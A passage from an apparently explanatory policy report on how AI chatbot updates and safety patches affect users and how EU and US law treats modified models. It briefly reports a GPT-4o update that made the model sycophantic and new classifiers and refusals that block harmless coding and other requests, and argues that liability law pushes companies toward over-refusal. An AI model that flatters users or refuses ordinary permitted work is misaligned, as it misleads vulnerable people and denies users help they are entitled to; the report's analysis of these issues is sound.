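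New models don't always get this reception. When Anthropic released Claude 4, negative posts fell by 10.5 points, and much of the discussion was about its coding agent, which had just become widely available. Opinion of OpenAI also improved after GPT-5.1 later in 2025, mainly because people complained less about GPT-5. By then, paying subscribers had GPT-4o back and everyone had had time to adjust, so GPT-5.1 may not explain all of the improvement. Users of Reddit's forums are also keener and more technical than ChatGPT users as a whole.

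### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. Keeman and Keeman tested this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's ten messages for each conversation. The researchers ran every script five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 answers. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

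| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at noticing a crisis but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. In the most serious failure, GPT-4o's average score for detecting the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges of a script in which a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm. GPT-5-mini's average never dropped below 7.8.

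Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and people remembered its best moments and overlooked its failures. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned to save it. The researchers reply that few ordinary users talked to o4-mini. That may be true, but it makes their explanation hard to test.

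A simpler explanation is that the scale doesn't measure what people missed. The judge rated validation and emotional attunement, but not humour, playfulness or familiar turns of phrase. All three models scored close to 9, which leaves little room to tell them apart. The researchers also used the API, so they may have tested an older GPT-4o than the one in ChatGPT. GPT-5-mini was not the model OpenAI offered subscribers in place of GPT-4o. The first author's company makes the scoring system, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians.

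The result on crises is more convincing than the one on empathy because the gap in the self-harm script was so wide, though it comes from only five runs per model. It also gives some reason to hope that a safety patch might make a model much better at noticing danger without making it noticeably less sympathetic.

### Replika's companions change overnight

Replika had made a more abrupt change in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The regulator cited reports that children could reach sexual content in the app, and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide, without warning the subscribers who paid for it. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied, "let's change the subject."

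Replika's safety patch went further than the danger required. The regulator was worried about children in Italy, but the patch also removed a feature that adults in other countries were paying for. Their complaint is simpler than that of GPT-4o's admirers, because Replika had sold them the feature by name.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts from Replika's Reddit forums before and after February 3. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from roughly a quarter of all posts to 38%. They did not rise like this in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63. The researchers also read 100 posts that a program had classified as sad, and in 40 the writer was mourning the loss of the companion itself.

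The comparison with other periods makes it very likely that the update caused the distress, although these posts are also self-selected and their wording can't establish a diagnosis. In a separate survey, 101 Replika users rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but not more so than the one with a close relative. The researchers recruited them on Replika forums, so the sample probably included few casual users.

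On March 24, Replika let everyone who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version. Choosing users by when they joined rather than by age makes little sense as a way to protect children, but it gave existing subscribers back what they had paid for.

An update can feel like a loss even when the product gets better. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine one of three updates and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn the original companion. The average rating was 14 if nothing had changed, 21 if the companion had become better at understanding language, and 40 if greater capability meant that it was now also in love with 600 other people. Users agreed that this last version was technically superior.

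### When a more accurate model makes people do worse

People who use AI as an ordinary tool also learn how a model behaves, and an update can make what they learned wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it about elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors are now among the elderly. Because she still trusts the software about these patients, she is more likely to make mistakes with them than before the update.

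The researchers tested this with a game in which paid volunteers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They gained 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average, so they could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

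Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin made mistakes only on objects it had already got wrong before, such as small blue squares, and their results improved. Other players got an equally accurate Marvin that made mistakes on objects it used to get right. They did worse than they would have done with no update, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

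The payments show how this can happen. A player who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts its advice on 80 of every 100 objects and earns 80 × 4, or 320 cents. If all 15 of the new Marvin's errors fall among those 80 objects and she still accepts its advice on them, she gains 65 × 4 cents and loses 15 × 16, which leaves 20 cents. This is the worst case, and she would soon notice the errors, but a doctor might not learn of her mistakes until weeks later.

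Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. An incompatible update makes new mistakes in cases where people have stopped checking the model's answers. In one of their tests on real hospital data, a retrained model predicted deaths better overall but got 60% of the old model's correct cases wrong. Penalising such errors during training reduced them, often with little loss of accuracy.

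Marvin had no personality, and its advice was either right or wrong. A language model's answers are harder to judge, because users rely partly on its tone. Suppose a chatbot used to sound hesitant when it was guessing, and a patch for friendliness makes it sound equally cheerful about everything. Its answers may be no less accurate, but people who relied on the hesitation will now accept more of its guesses.

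Bad experiences can also make people avoid later updates. Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014), in *Betrayed By Updates*, interviewed Windows users without specialist knowledge. After an update caused them trouble, they often decided not to install others, including ones that mattered for security, so an unpopular change to a menu could leave a computer open to attack.

ChatGPT's subscribers can't skip an update, but they can switch to something else. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that before GPT-4o was retired, some were using the API to build their own versions of it. These versions presumably lack ChatGPT's routing for people in distress. If the most attached users were also the most vulnerable, removing the model for their safety could have left some of them with less protection than before.

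*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and notes that people tend to assume updates are improvements. So the aim after a patch shouldn't simply be to restore trust. The doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example, for instance, needed to trust her software less, at least about elderly patients.

### Notice, choice and a way back

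Research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* suggests that merely telling people a model has changed can help repair their trust after it has failed. But the doctor would need to know *what* had changed. A message that her software is now 98% accurate would make her trust it more in the very cases where she should trust it less.

Notice didn't prevent anger over the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025, and one user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". It gave 15 days' notice in 2026, yet Wu found the most posts around that February retirement. The two removals aren't a fair comparison, because OpenAI soon reversed the first and not the second. Notice still helps users by letting them finish a project or save their conversations.

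Letting users choose their model more directly addresses the complaint that changes are forced on them, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues advise companies to keep established models available during a transition where they can. However, users have to actually get the model they choose. After September 2025, subscribers could select GPT-4o but not keep it for an emotional conversation. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, about a fifth objected to routing, safety mechanisms or other interventions in how the model behaved.

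The best evidence on reversibility comes from another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that left their companion either unchanged or cold and uninterested. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original.

| Average mourning, out of 100 | No way back | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
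| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to return cut the effect of the coldness from 42 points to 23, but it also made people more uneasy when nothing had changed, perhaps because they suspected the company was hiding something. These users were reacting to an imagined update, and the researchers measured mourning rather than trust. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who get a real companion back trust the company as they did before.

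After a safety patch, a company can't keep offering the old version if it endangers people who don't use it. GPT-4o mainly endangered its own users, and adults may normally take risks with their own wellbeing. But people who are losing touch with reality can't judge that risk well, and the model's agreement may be helping to mislead them. Keeping GPT-4o for subscribers while routing the most dangerous conversations to other models was therefore a sensible compromise. It would have been better if OpenAI had also explained the danger and said how long the arrangement would last.

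Trust also depends on whether a company keeps its promises. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", but OpenAI gave subscribers 15 days when it announced the retirement. In the same announcement, it promised always to be clear about what was changing and when. Subscribers who remembered Altman's promise had little reason to rely on this one.

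## When a changed product counts as a new one

People who loved GPT-4o thought of its successor as a different product. A product regulator would ask whether the change had created a danger nobody had assessed, and who would be responsible if someone were hurt.

Consumer law compares a product with what the company promised, while product regulation compares it with the version assessed before sale, so a change can matter under one but not the other. A companion chatbot that turns cold overnight may be worthless to its subscribers but no more dangerous than before. A hospital program that becomes slightly less accurate for elderly patients may look the same to its buyer and still need a new assessment.

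EU regulators treat a product as new, or require a new assessment, after a "substantial modification." Several EU laws use this term, with slightly different tests, and American rules for medical devices contain a similar idea.

### Planned and unplanned changes to high-risk systems

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the term to the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a changed product is new if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes the nature of the hazard or raises the risk. Somebody must then supply the product or put it into service. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance with the rules. Most safety patches would count as maintenance because they are meant to lower a risk.

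The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has a wider test for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or work as medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's safety requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

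This wording doesn't require the risk to rise. Schnurr calls the definition "direction-neutral", because a modification could even take a system out of the high-risk category. His list of changes that might affect compliance includes replacing guardrails and reconfiguring filters. A safety patch could therefore be a substantial modification, for instance if a new filter made the system less accurate for one group of people.

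Suppose a vendor sells employers a tool that uses Fable 5 to rank job applicants, and Anthropic tightens its biology classifier. The CVs of virologists and toxicologists now go to a weaker model, while other CVs still go to Fable 5. The vendor hasn't changed its product, but the tool now treats one group of applicants differently. As the provider of a high-risk system, the vendor would have to decide whether Anthropic's change required a new assessment.

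Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital. A program estimates the risks of surgery, and its maker updates it following a plan that the original assessment covered. Other programs use its scores to advise on anaesthesia and to set the alarms on the ward. Those other programs may now perform worse, although nobody has changed them and no product has undergone a substantial modification.

A system counts as new after a substantial modification and needs a new conformity assessment, but the Blue Guide doesn't require repeating tests on parts the change didn't affect. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, carry out the assessment themselves. If another company makes the modification, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

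A company can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that a personnel department becomes a provider as soon as it uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if people check the results. Schnurr is less sure that this applies when staff use a chatbot only to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. His caution seems right for summaries, though a summary that leaves out a qualification can affect who gets the job.

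These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

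The Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment clarified its scope. The high-risk rules apply to such a system only if its design later changes significantly, which gives companies an incentive to leave old designs alone. A thorough redesign to make an old hiring tool fairer, for example, could bring it under the rules.

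### One third of the training compute

Fable 5, as Anthropic sells it to the programmer, is a general assistant and not a high-risk system, so the rules for general-purpose models are more relevant. Those rules have applied since August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

Under the AI Act, modifying a model can produce a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much modification this takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this for downstream modifiers, companies that modify a model somebody else developed. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is roughly the danger that the most advanced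 models pose to society as a whole. One sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) as training the original model.

If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. A patch that trains the model to refuse more requests might use 10²¹ operations, or about 0.003% of that threshold. A company could install more than 33,000 such patches before their total reached it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up, so it is unclear whether even that many patches would meet the threshold.

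A patch that small can still transform a model's behaviour. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. With 10²¹ operations, a company could train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens, far more than it takes to teach the model to refuse a subject. Hacker and Holweg give the example of fine-tuning an advanced model on hate speech. The resulting chatbot would be much more dangerous than the original, however little computing the training took. Editing a system prompt or changing a router requires no training.

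The threshold can also depend on what the modifier knows. If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into an advanced model, the guidelines replace the usual threshold with a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modification that uses 10²⁵ operations on a model that took 10²⁶ to train would therefore be below the threshold if the company knows the training compute, but about three times the threshold if it can't find out or estimate that figure.

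Official and legal summaries differ on how strict the compute threshold is. The European Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. The guidelines themselves treat the third only as an indicative criterion. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats it as a presumption, with significant change judged case by case. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a judge could decide that a modification below the threshold had produced a new model.

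None of this applies to a company's changes to its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the final guidelines apply the compute threshold only to downstream companies, whereas under the draft, the original provider's modifications could also have created a new model. A model's lifecycle now begins with its main pre-training run, and it remains the same model whatever its developer later does to it. If Anthropic trained Fable 5 to refuse every request for code, it would still be the same model under the guidelines. Two models with different names could also count as one if a company had trained both from the same base.

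A company still has duties when its changed model counts as the same model. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks before key decisions. It must also keep the model's documentation up to date. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice add reporting duties. This approach makes sense because, if a company has to keep assessing its model, nobody needs to decide whether each update makes it a new one. But it gives outsiders no obvious moment to check whether the company has complied.

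Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold for modifiers but add an assessment of whether the modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. That assessment would catch the hate-speech model. A company can count operations before training starts, but it can measure behaviour only afterwards. The count is therefore a quick way to identify very large modifications, but a low count is poor evidence that a modification is harmless.

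### Keeping security updates separate

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, from baby monitors to computer programs. Manufacturers have had reporting duties since September 11, 2026, and most of their other duties start on December 11, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act covers apps and the remote computing they need to work, so it probably applies to the servers behind a chatbot's phone app. It may not cover a chatbot available only through a website.

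The Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification much as the AI Act does. A change made after the product went on sale qualifies if it affects compliance with the essential security requirements or alters the intended purpose. In draft guidance that Schnurr describes, the Commission suggested checking whether an update opens new ways to attack the product or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. The final guidance, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, contains 67 practical examples but is not binding. An update that only closes a security hole will normally not make the product new.

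Manufacturers must also supply security updates separately from functional ones "where technically feasible", according to Sorena AI's *CRA Security Updates vs Functionality Updates FAQ* (2026). Customers can then accept a repair without also accepting a redesign. Separate updates would have helped Peloton's customers, who received a safety lock and a membership requirement in the same update. They should also make people less likely to refuse updates that protect them.

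AI companies can release some safety patches separately more easily than others. A company can add a classifier without changing anything else. Retraining is harder to divide up, but a company could still train the safety change by itself and release the new personality a month later, so that customers could at least tell which change had caused a problem.

Separate delivery wouldn't have helped the programmer, because the same filter blocks both the attack and her debugging. It is unclear whether Fable 5's July classifier was a security update in the Act's sense. It closed a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, as a security update might, but the people most at risk were the owners of other computers that an attacker might use Fable 5 against.

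### Who is liable after an update

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm from defective products. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not merely because a chatbot has become less useful.

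A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect came from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company has that control as long as it can supply updates, so the company behind a hosted chatbot nearly always has it. It could therefore be liable for a patch that made the chatbot dangerous or for failing to patch a dangerous chatbot. The maker of a downloaded model is less likely to be liable if it offered the user a corrected version that the user never installed.

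Together with the consumer rules, this gives companies a strong reason to make their chatbots refuse too much. If the carers' chatbot gives Marta the wrong dose and her father ends up in hospital, the company may have to compensate him for his injuries. If the chatbot refuses to give a dose, the most she might do is leave and get €13.33 back. A cautious company would rather pay many such refunds than face one injury claim. A refusal could also lead to an injury if Marta then guessed the dose, but her father would have to show that people were entitled to expect the chatbot to keep him safe by answering.

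The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it as a manufacturer. The test for a substantial modification is the one in the relevant safety rules or, if they have none, a test much like the Blue Guide's. Hacker and Holweg want a company to become a new manufacturer under the directive if, and only if, it becomes a new provider under the AI Act.

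For now, a modified model may count as a new product under liability law but not as a new model under the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which the Commission says don't apply to liability law. For example, a firm might take gpt-oss-120b, remove its caution about medicines with a small amount of training, and sell the result to clinics. The training would use far less compute than the guidelines' threshold of a third of the original, so the firm might have no duties as the provider of a new general-purpose model. If the model's advice then harmed a patient, the firm could still be liable as the manufacturer because its change had increased the risk.

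When a maker substantially modifies its own product, the update counts as a new release for liability purposes, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. An older chatbot could also come under the new directive if its maker substantially modified it after December 9. A patch that only reduces danger shouldn't normally have either effect, unless the relevant safety rules count such a change as substantial.

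### Recalls, enhancements and plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long had to distinguish repairs to medical devices from improvements. In guidance from 2014, it describes an enhancement as a change that improves a device's performance or quality without remedying a violation of the law. If the change does remedy a violation, the FDA treats it as a recall, even if the maker corrects the device with a software update and no one returns it. Fixing a heart monitor that misses dangerous rhythms it was supposed to detect would be a recall, while updating a working monitor to detect an additional rhythm would be an enhancement.

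An enhancement can be a bigger change than a repair. Makers of many moderate-risk devices need FDA clearance before selling them, and must apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness or is a major change in intended use. Adding the extra rhythm might require a new application, while a repair might not. According to the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a maker probably doesn't need to apply again if the change only restores the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version, or only strengthens its cybersecurity without any other effect.

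The FDA regulates software as a device only when its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and ChatGPT and Claude are general assistants. The FDA's questions still work fairly well for sorting the cases in this report. OpenAI's rollback of the sycophantic GPT-4o came close to restoring an earlier version, although the added instruction against flattery complicates the comparison. Fable 5's July classifier would qualify for neither exception, because no earlier version had it and it affected ordinary debugging.

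Under the 2017 guidance, a change also likely requires a new application if it adds or alters a control against a risk of significant harm. A new safety filter is such a control. This applies even when the maker is trying to make the product safer, because a badly designed control can fail or cause harm of its own. For example, nurses can learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with its device application. For AI devices, the FDA expects the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test each one, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a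 new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider set out in the initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

| Rules | Change that matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | A new assessment; an outside modifier becomes the provider |
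| AI Act, general-purpose models | Another company's significant change, with a third of the training compute as an indicator | That company becomes a provider, with duties limited to its modification |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A change that affects compliance with security requirements or alters the intended purpose | The product counts as new and must comply again |
| Product Liability Directive | A change that is substantial under safety rules, or that unexpectedly alters the product and its risks | An outside modifier becomes a manufacturer; the time limit on claims restarts |
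| FDA device rules | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | A new application, unless an approved plan covers the change |

### Would advance approval suit AI models?

A plan approved in advance would suit some patches to chatbots. Anthropic's retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier had a clear purpose, a repeatable method and results the company could measure. A plan might require each new classifier to catch at least as many dangerous requests as the old one, and to block no more than 1% of the harmless requests that currently work. Anthropic could install a version that met both requirements the same day, but would have to ask for a review if it didn't. A limit on blocking harmless requests would have required Anthropic to defend the new refusals that RefusalBench found in Claude Opus 4.7, or to narrow the filter before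 biologists ran into it.

Changes to the weights are harder to plan for. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. A plan OpenAI wrote then would probably have omitted that test too, and a reviewer might have approved it. A medical device usually has one use, so its maker can list most of the ways it might fail. That is harder for ChatGPT, which people use for purposes as different as coping with grief and preparing tax returns.

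The AI company would also have an incentive to write a vague plan. Schnurr notes that providers of high-risk systems choose strategically how much their initial assessment should cover, because a broad one leaves fewer later changes to reassess. A plan for "improvements to safety and tone" would permit almost anything. The FDA limits this problem by asking for specific changes that the maker can test. A chatbot regulator would need similar limits, and experts who could judge the quality of the tests.

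Advance approval therefore seems reasonable for changes to classifiers, routing rules and limits on agents' permissions, where a company can describe the change and count what it breaks. It works poorly for personality changes, at least until companies have better tests for them. Regulators can also approve a bad change, as Germany's vehicle authority did with Volkswagen's software update.

### Urgent fixes and large changes

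One objection to treating patches as new products is that people could get hurt while a company waited for permission. If OpenAI had needed a 30-day review before rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o, hundreds of millions of people would have had the dangerous version for another month. A company might also avoid looking for faults if every repair meant weeks of paperwork.

The objection is weaker for rollbacks, because somebody has already assessed the earlier version. It is also weaker where companies assess their own systems, as most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems will under the AI Act. Such a provider must act immediately if it has reason to think its system breaks the rules, and it can switch the system off while repairing it. Anthropic in effect did this when it suspended Fable 5 until the new classifier was ready. But a suspension takes the whole product away from everyone,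 so a quick patch often disrupts customers less.

Exempting all safety patches from review would let companies avoid review of large changes that deserve it, such as Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, because almost any change can have a safety reason. A company could replace a chatbot's whole personality, describe the change as protection against emotional dependence, and release it without anyone checking whether the new version handled suicidal users better or worse.

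Small changes can also add up to a large one without triggering a review. Suppose each of 20 updates breaks 1% of the uses that still work, and none of the lost uses returns. After the last update, about 82% (0.99²⁰) of the original uses remain, so almost a fifth have been lost even though no single update looked important. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has amounted to a substantial modification. His support for this safeguard is more persuasive because he generally favours leaving routine updates alone, and his paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He warns, however, that the safeguard would add to companies' work.

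The best answer to both problems is to let companies install urgent patches immediately and review the large ones afterwards. The FDA similarly lets makers of the riskiest medical devices put certain safety changes to warnings and manufacturing into effect while it reviews them. A company that patched a chatbot this way would have to test the old and new versions on the same requests within a few weeks, and narrow or withdraw the patch if it had done more damage than the danger justified.

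Whether a patch gets this review should depend on how much it changes behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers based on a model's capabilities, drift in its behaviour, and changes to components such as classifiers and routers. They point out that current obligations apply mainly to the model's weights, although many changes are made to the system around them. Under their approach, a new classifier could trigger a review even though it adds nothing to the model's training compute.

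A later review is less effective in some ways, because the company has already moved its customers to the new version and the people harmed most may have left. A review after 30 days would have come too late for the sycophantic GPT-4o. But it would suit Fable 5's July classifier, since Anthropic could protect strangers from the Amazon researchers' technique on the first day and use the following month to find out how much ordinary debugging the classifier had blocked.

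## What must be disclosed about an update

Outsiders can't review a patch they don't know about. Anthropic announced Fable 5's July classifier on the day the model returned and warned that it would block some harmless coding requests. OpenAI did little to announce its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and its release notes contained too little information about it. California and the EU now require AI companies to disclose a good deal about their most advanced models. But lawmakers were mainly worried about changes that make a model more dangerous, so a company can often stay silent about a patch that makes its model safer and less useful.

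### What users, developers and regulators need

The programmer needs to know which of her tasks may stop working, why the company made the change, and what she can do about it. The company should tell her about a planned change early enough for her to finish a project. It can tell her about an urgent patch the same day, and again when the filter blocks a request, since many people never read announcements. If she is a consumer in the EU, Article 19 may also entitle her to advance notice and a chance to end her contract.

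A developer who has built a product on the model needs more technical information, such as the affected model names, the time of the change and what the API returns when it blocks a request. If an online shop uses the model to answer customers, and a new filter returns an empty answer that the shop's program isn't written to handle, the customers will find the problem before the developer does. For planned changes, she needs access to both versions for a week or two so she can test each. For urgent ones, she needs a changelog entry that her software can read, published when the change takes effect.

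A regulator needs to know what danger the company found, how well the patch works against it, and how many harmless requests the patch blocks. The company can send this in confidence, so the report can include details that would help an attacker. The company should report before release if the change might create a new danger, and within a few days if it only adds protection.

### California's transparency reports

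The main American rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must include the release date, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe to what extent outside evaluators took part. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

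SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so each large developer sets its own test for when a changed model needs a new report and must explain that test in a published framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) serves this purpose in California and is also the public summary of the company's safety framework in the EU.

The frameworks also leave companies free to change their safeguards. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists safety training, system prompts and filters, and adds that the company may change its approach to improve it. xAI says it may share benchmark results "upon new major releases", so a filter added between releases might come with no new results. Before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The test also contains harmless questions, but this limit doesn't apply to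 them. If xAI published the share of harmless questions its models answered before and after each patch, biologists could see how much help they had lost.

A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to list the changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of their revisions. The companies did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even in general terms. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to identify those changes than ones that strengthened a commitment. A language model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, which makes the percentages less certain.

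Anthropic's record is mixed. For several years it has let readers compare versions of its voluntary safety policy, and since version 2.2 it has published a marked-up copy of every revision. It also lists the changes to its separate SB 53 compliance framework, but Zhu found that it had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list. When Anthropic introduced that framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It also proposed a federal law under which developers would update their system cards after substantial modifications.

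Zhu distinguishes a justification, which explains why a company changed something, from a list of what it changed. Customers need that list for patches too. "We improved safety" is a justification, and the programmer can't tell from it whether her debugging requests will still work.

### What the EU's Code requires

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to update a model's documentation to reflect "relevant changes", including new versions. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give part of the documentation to developers who build on the model, and must normally answer a developer's further questions within 14 days if the developer needs the information to understand the model's limits or comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office can request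 the documentation, but the Code only encourages companies to publish it.

For models that might endanger society as a whole, signatories also write a Model Report, which explains why they consider the risks acceptable. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to update the report when there are reasonable grounds to think this explanation has been materially undermined. Further training, new tools or a near miss could all do so. If a company deliberately makes a change that requires updating the report, it must finish the updated report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It then normally has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report, with a changelog.

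The Amazon researchers' technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards might have counted as a near miss. If so, it would have required a signatory in Anthropic's position to update its report. The new classifier reduced the danger, so adding it would probably not have required a report update by itself, and the company could have installed it immediately.

### Misleading statements and omissions

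EU consumer law comes closest to a general duty to announce a harmful patch. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) bans companies from withholding from consumers the fact that a software update will "negatively impact" their use of a digital service. Member states had to apply the ban from September 27, 2026. The directive's recitals say it covers any update, including security updates. Unlike the right to leave under Article 19, the ban has no exception for minor harm.

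The ban came too late to cover GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 or Fable 5's July classifier. It probably covers similar changes now, because it expressly applies to digital services, which companies routinely update on their own servers, and excluding those updates would defeat much of its purpose. Companies could dispute this because the recitals give the example of a consumer invited to update her smartphone, whereas an AI company adds a filter on its own servers without asking users to install anything.

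A company might also avoid learning what its patch broke, since it can't withhold information it doesn't have. Under the recitals, companies that develop an update are generally expected to have that information, which limits this excuse. Testing a new filter on harmless requests before release therefore helps a company comply and also helps its customers.

The same directive bans presenting an update as necessary when it only enhances a product's features. A company that gave its model a livelier personality and called the update a safety patch could break this rule. The new bans are part of the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), which applies "before, during and after a commercial transaction", so a misleading explanation to existing subscribers can be unlawful even if it attracts no new customers.

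In the United States, SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that exaggerated how well its filter stopped large cyberattacks might break this rule. If it claimed the filter would not affect ordinary coding when its own tests showed otherwise, customers would have to rely on general consumer protection law.

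Staff at the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, have warned that quietly changing terms to use existing customers' data more freely may be unfair or deceptive. Nearly two decades earlier, the agency accused Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading lessons, of changing its privacy policy to share customers' data without telling them. The warning is about privacy, but the same reasoning fits a company that attracts subscribers with a specific promise about its chatbot and then quietly breaks it. The reasoning is of little use when an updated chatbot refuses a request that the company never promised it would answer.

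### Where refusals, personalities and permissions fall outside

A new refusal normally makes a model less dangerous, so a company can reasonably decide that adding one isn't a substantial modification under California's SB 53 and doesn't undermine its EU Model Report. Even when a company releases a new model and must publish a transparency report, SB 53 doesn't require it to count the harmless requests that the old model answered and the new one refuses. Anthropic could have complied with SB 53 without mentioning any of the 23 new refusals that RefusalBench found in Claude Opus 4.7.

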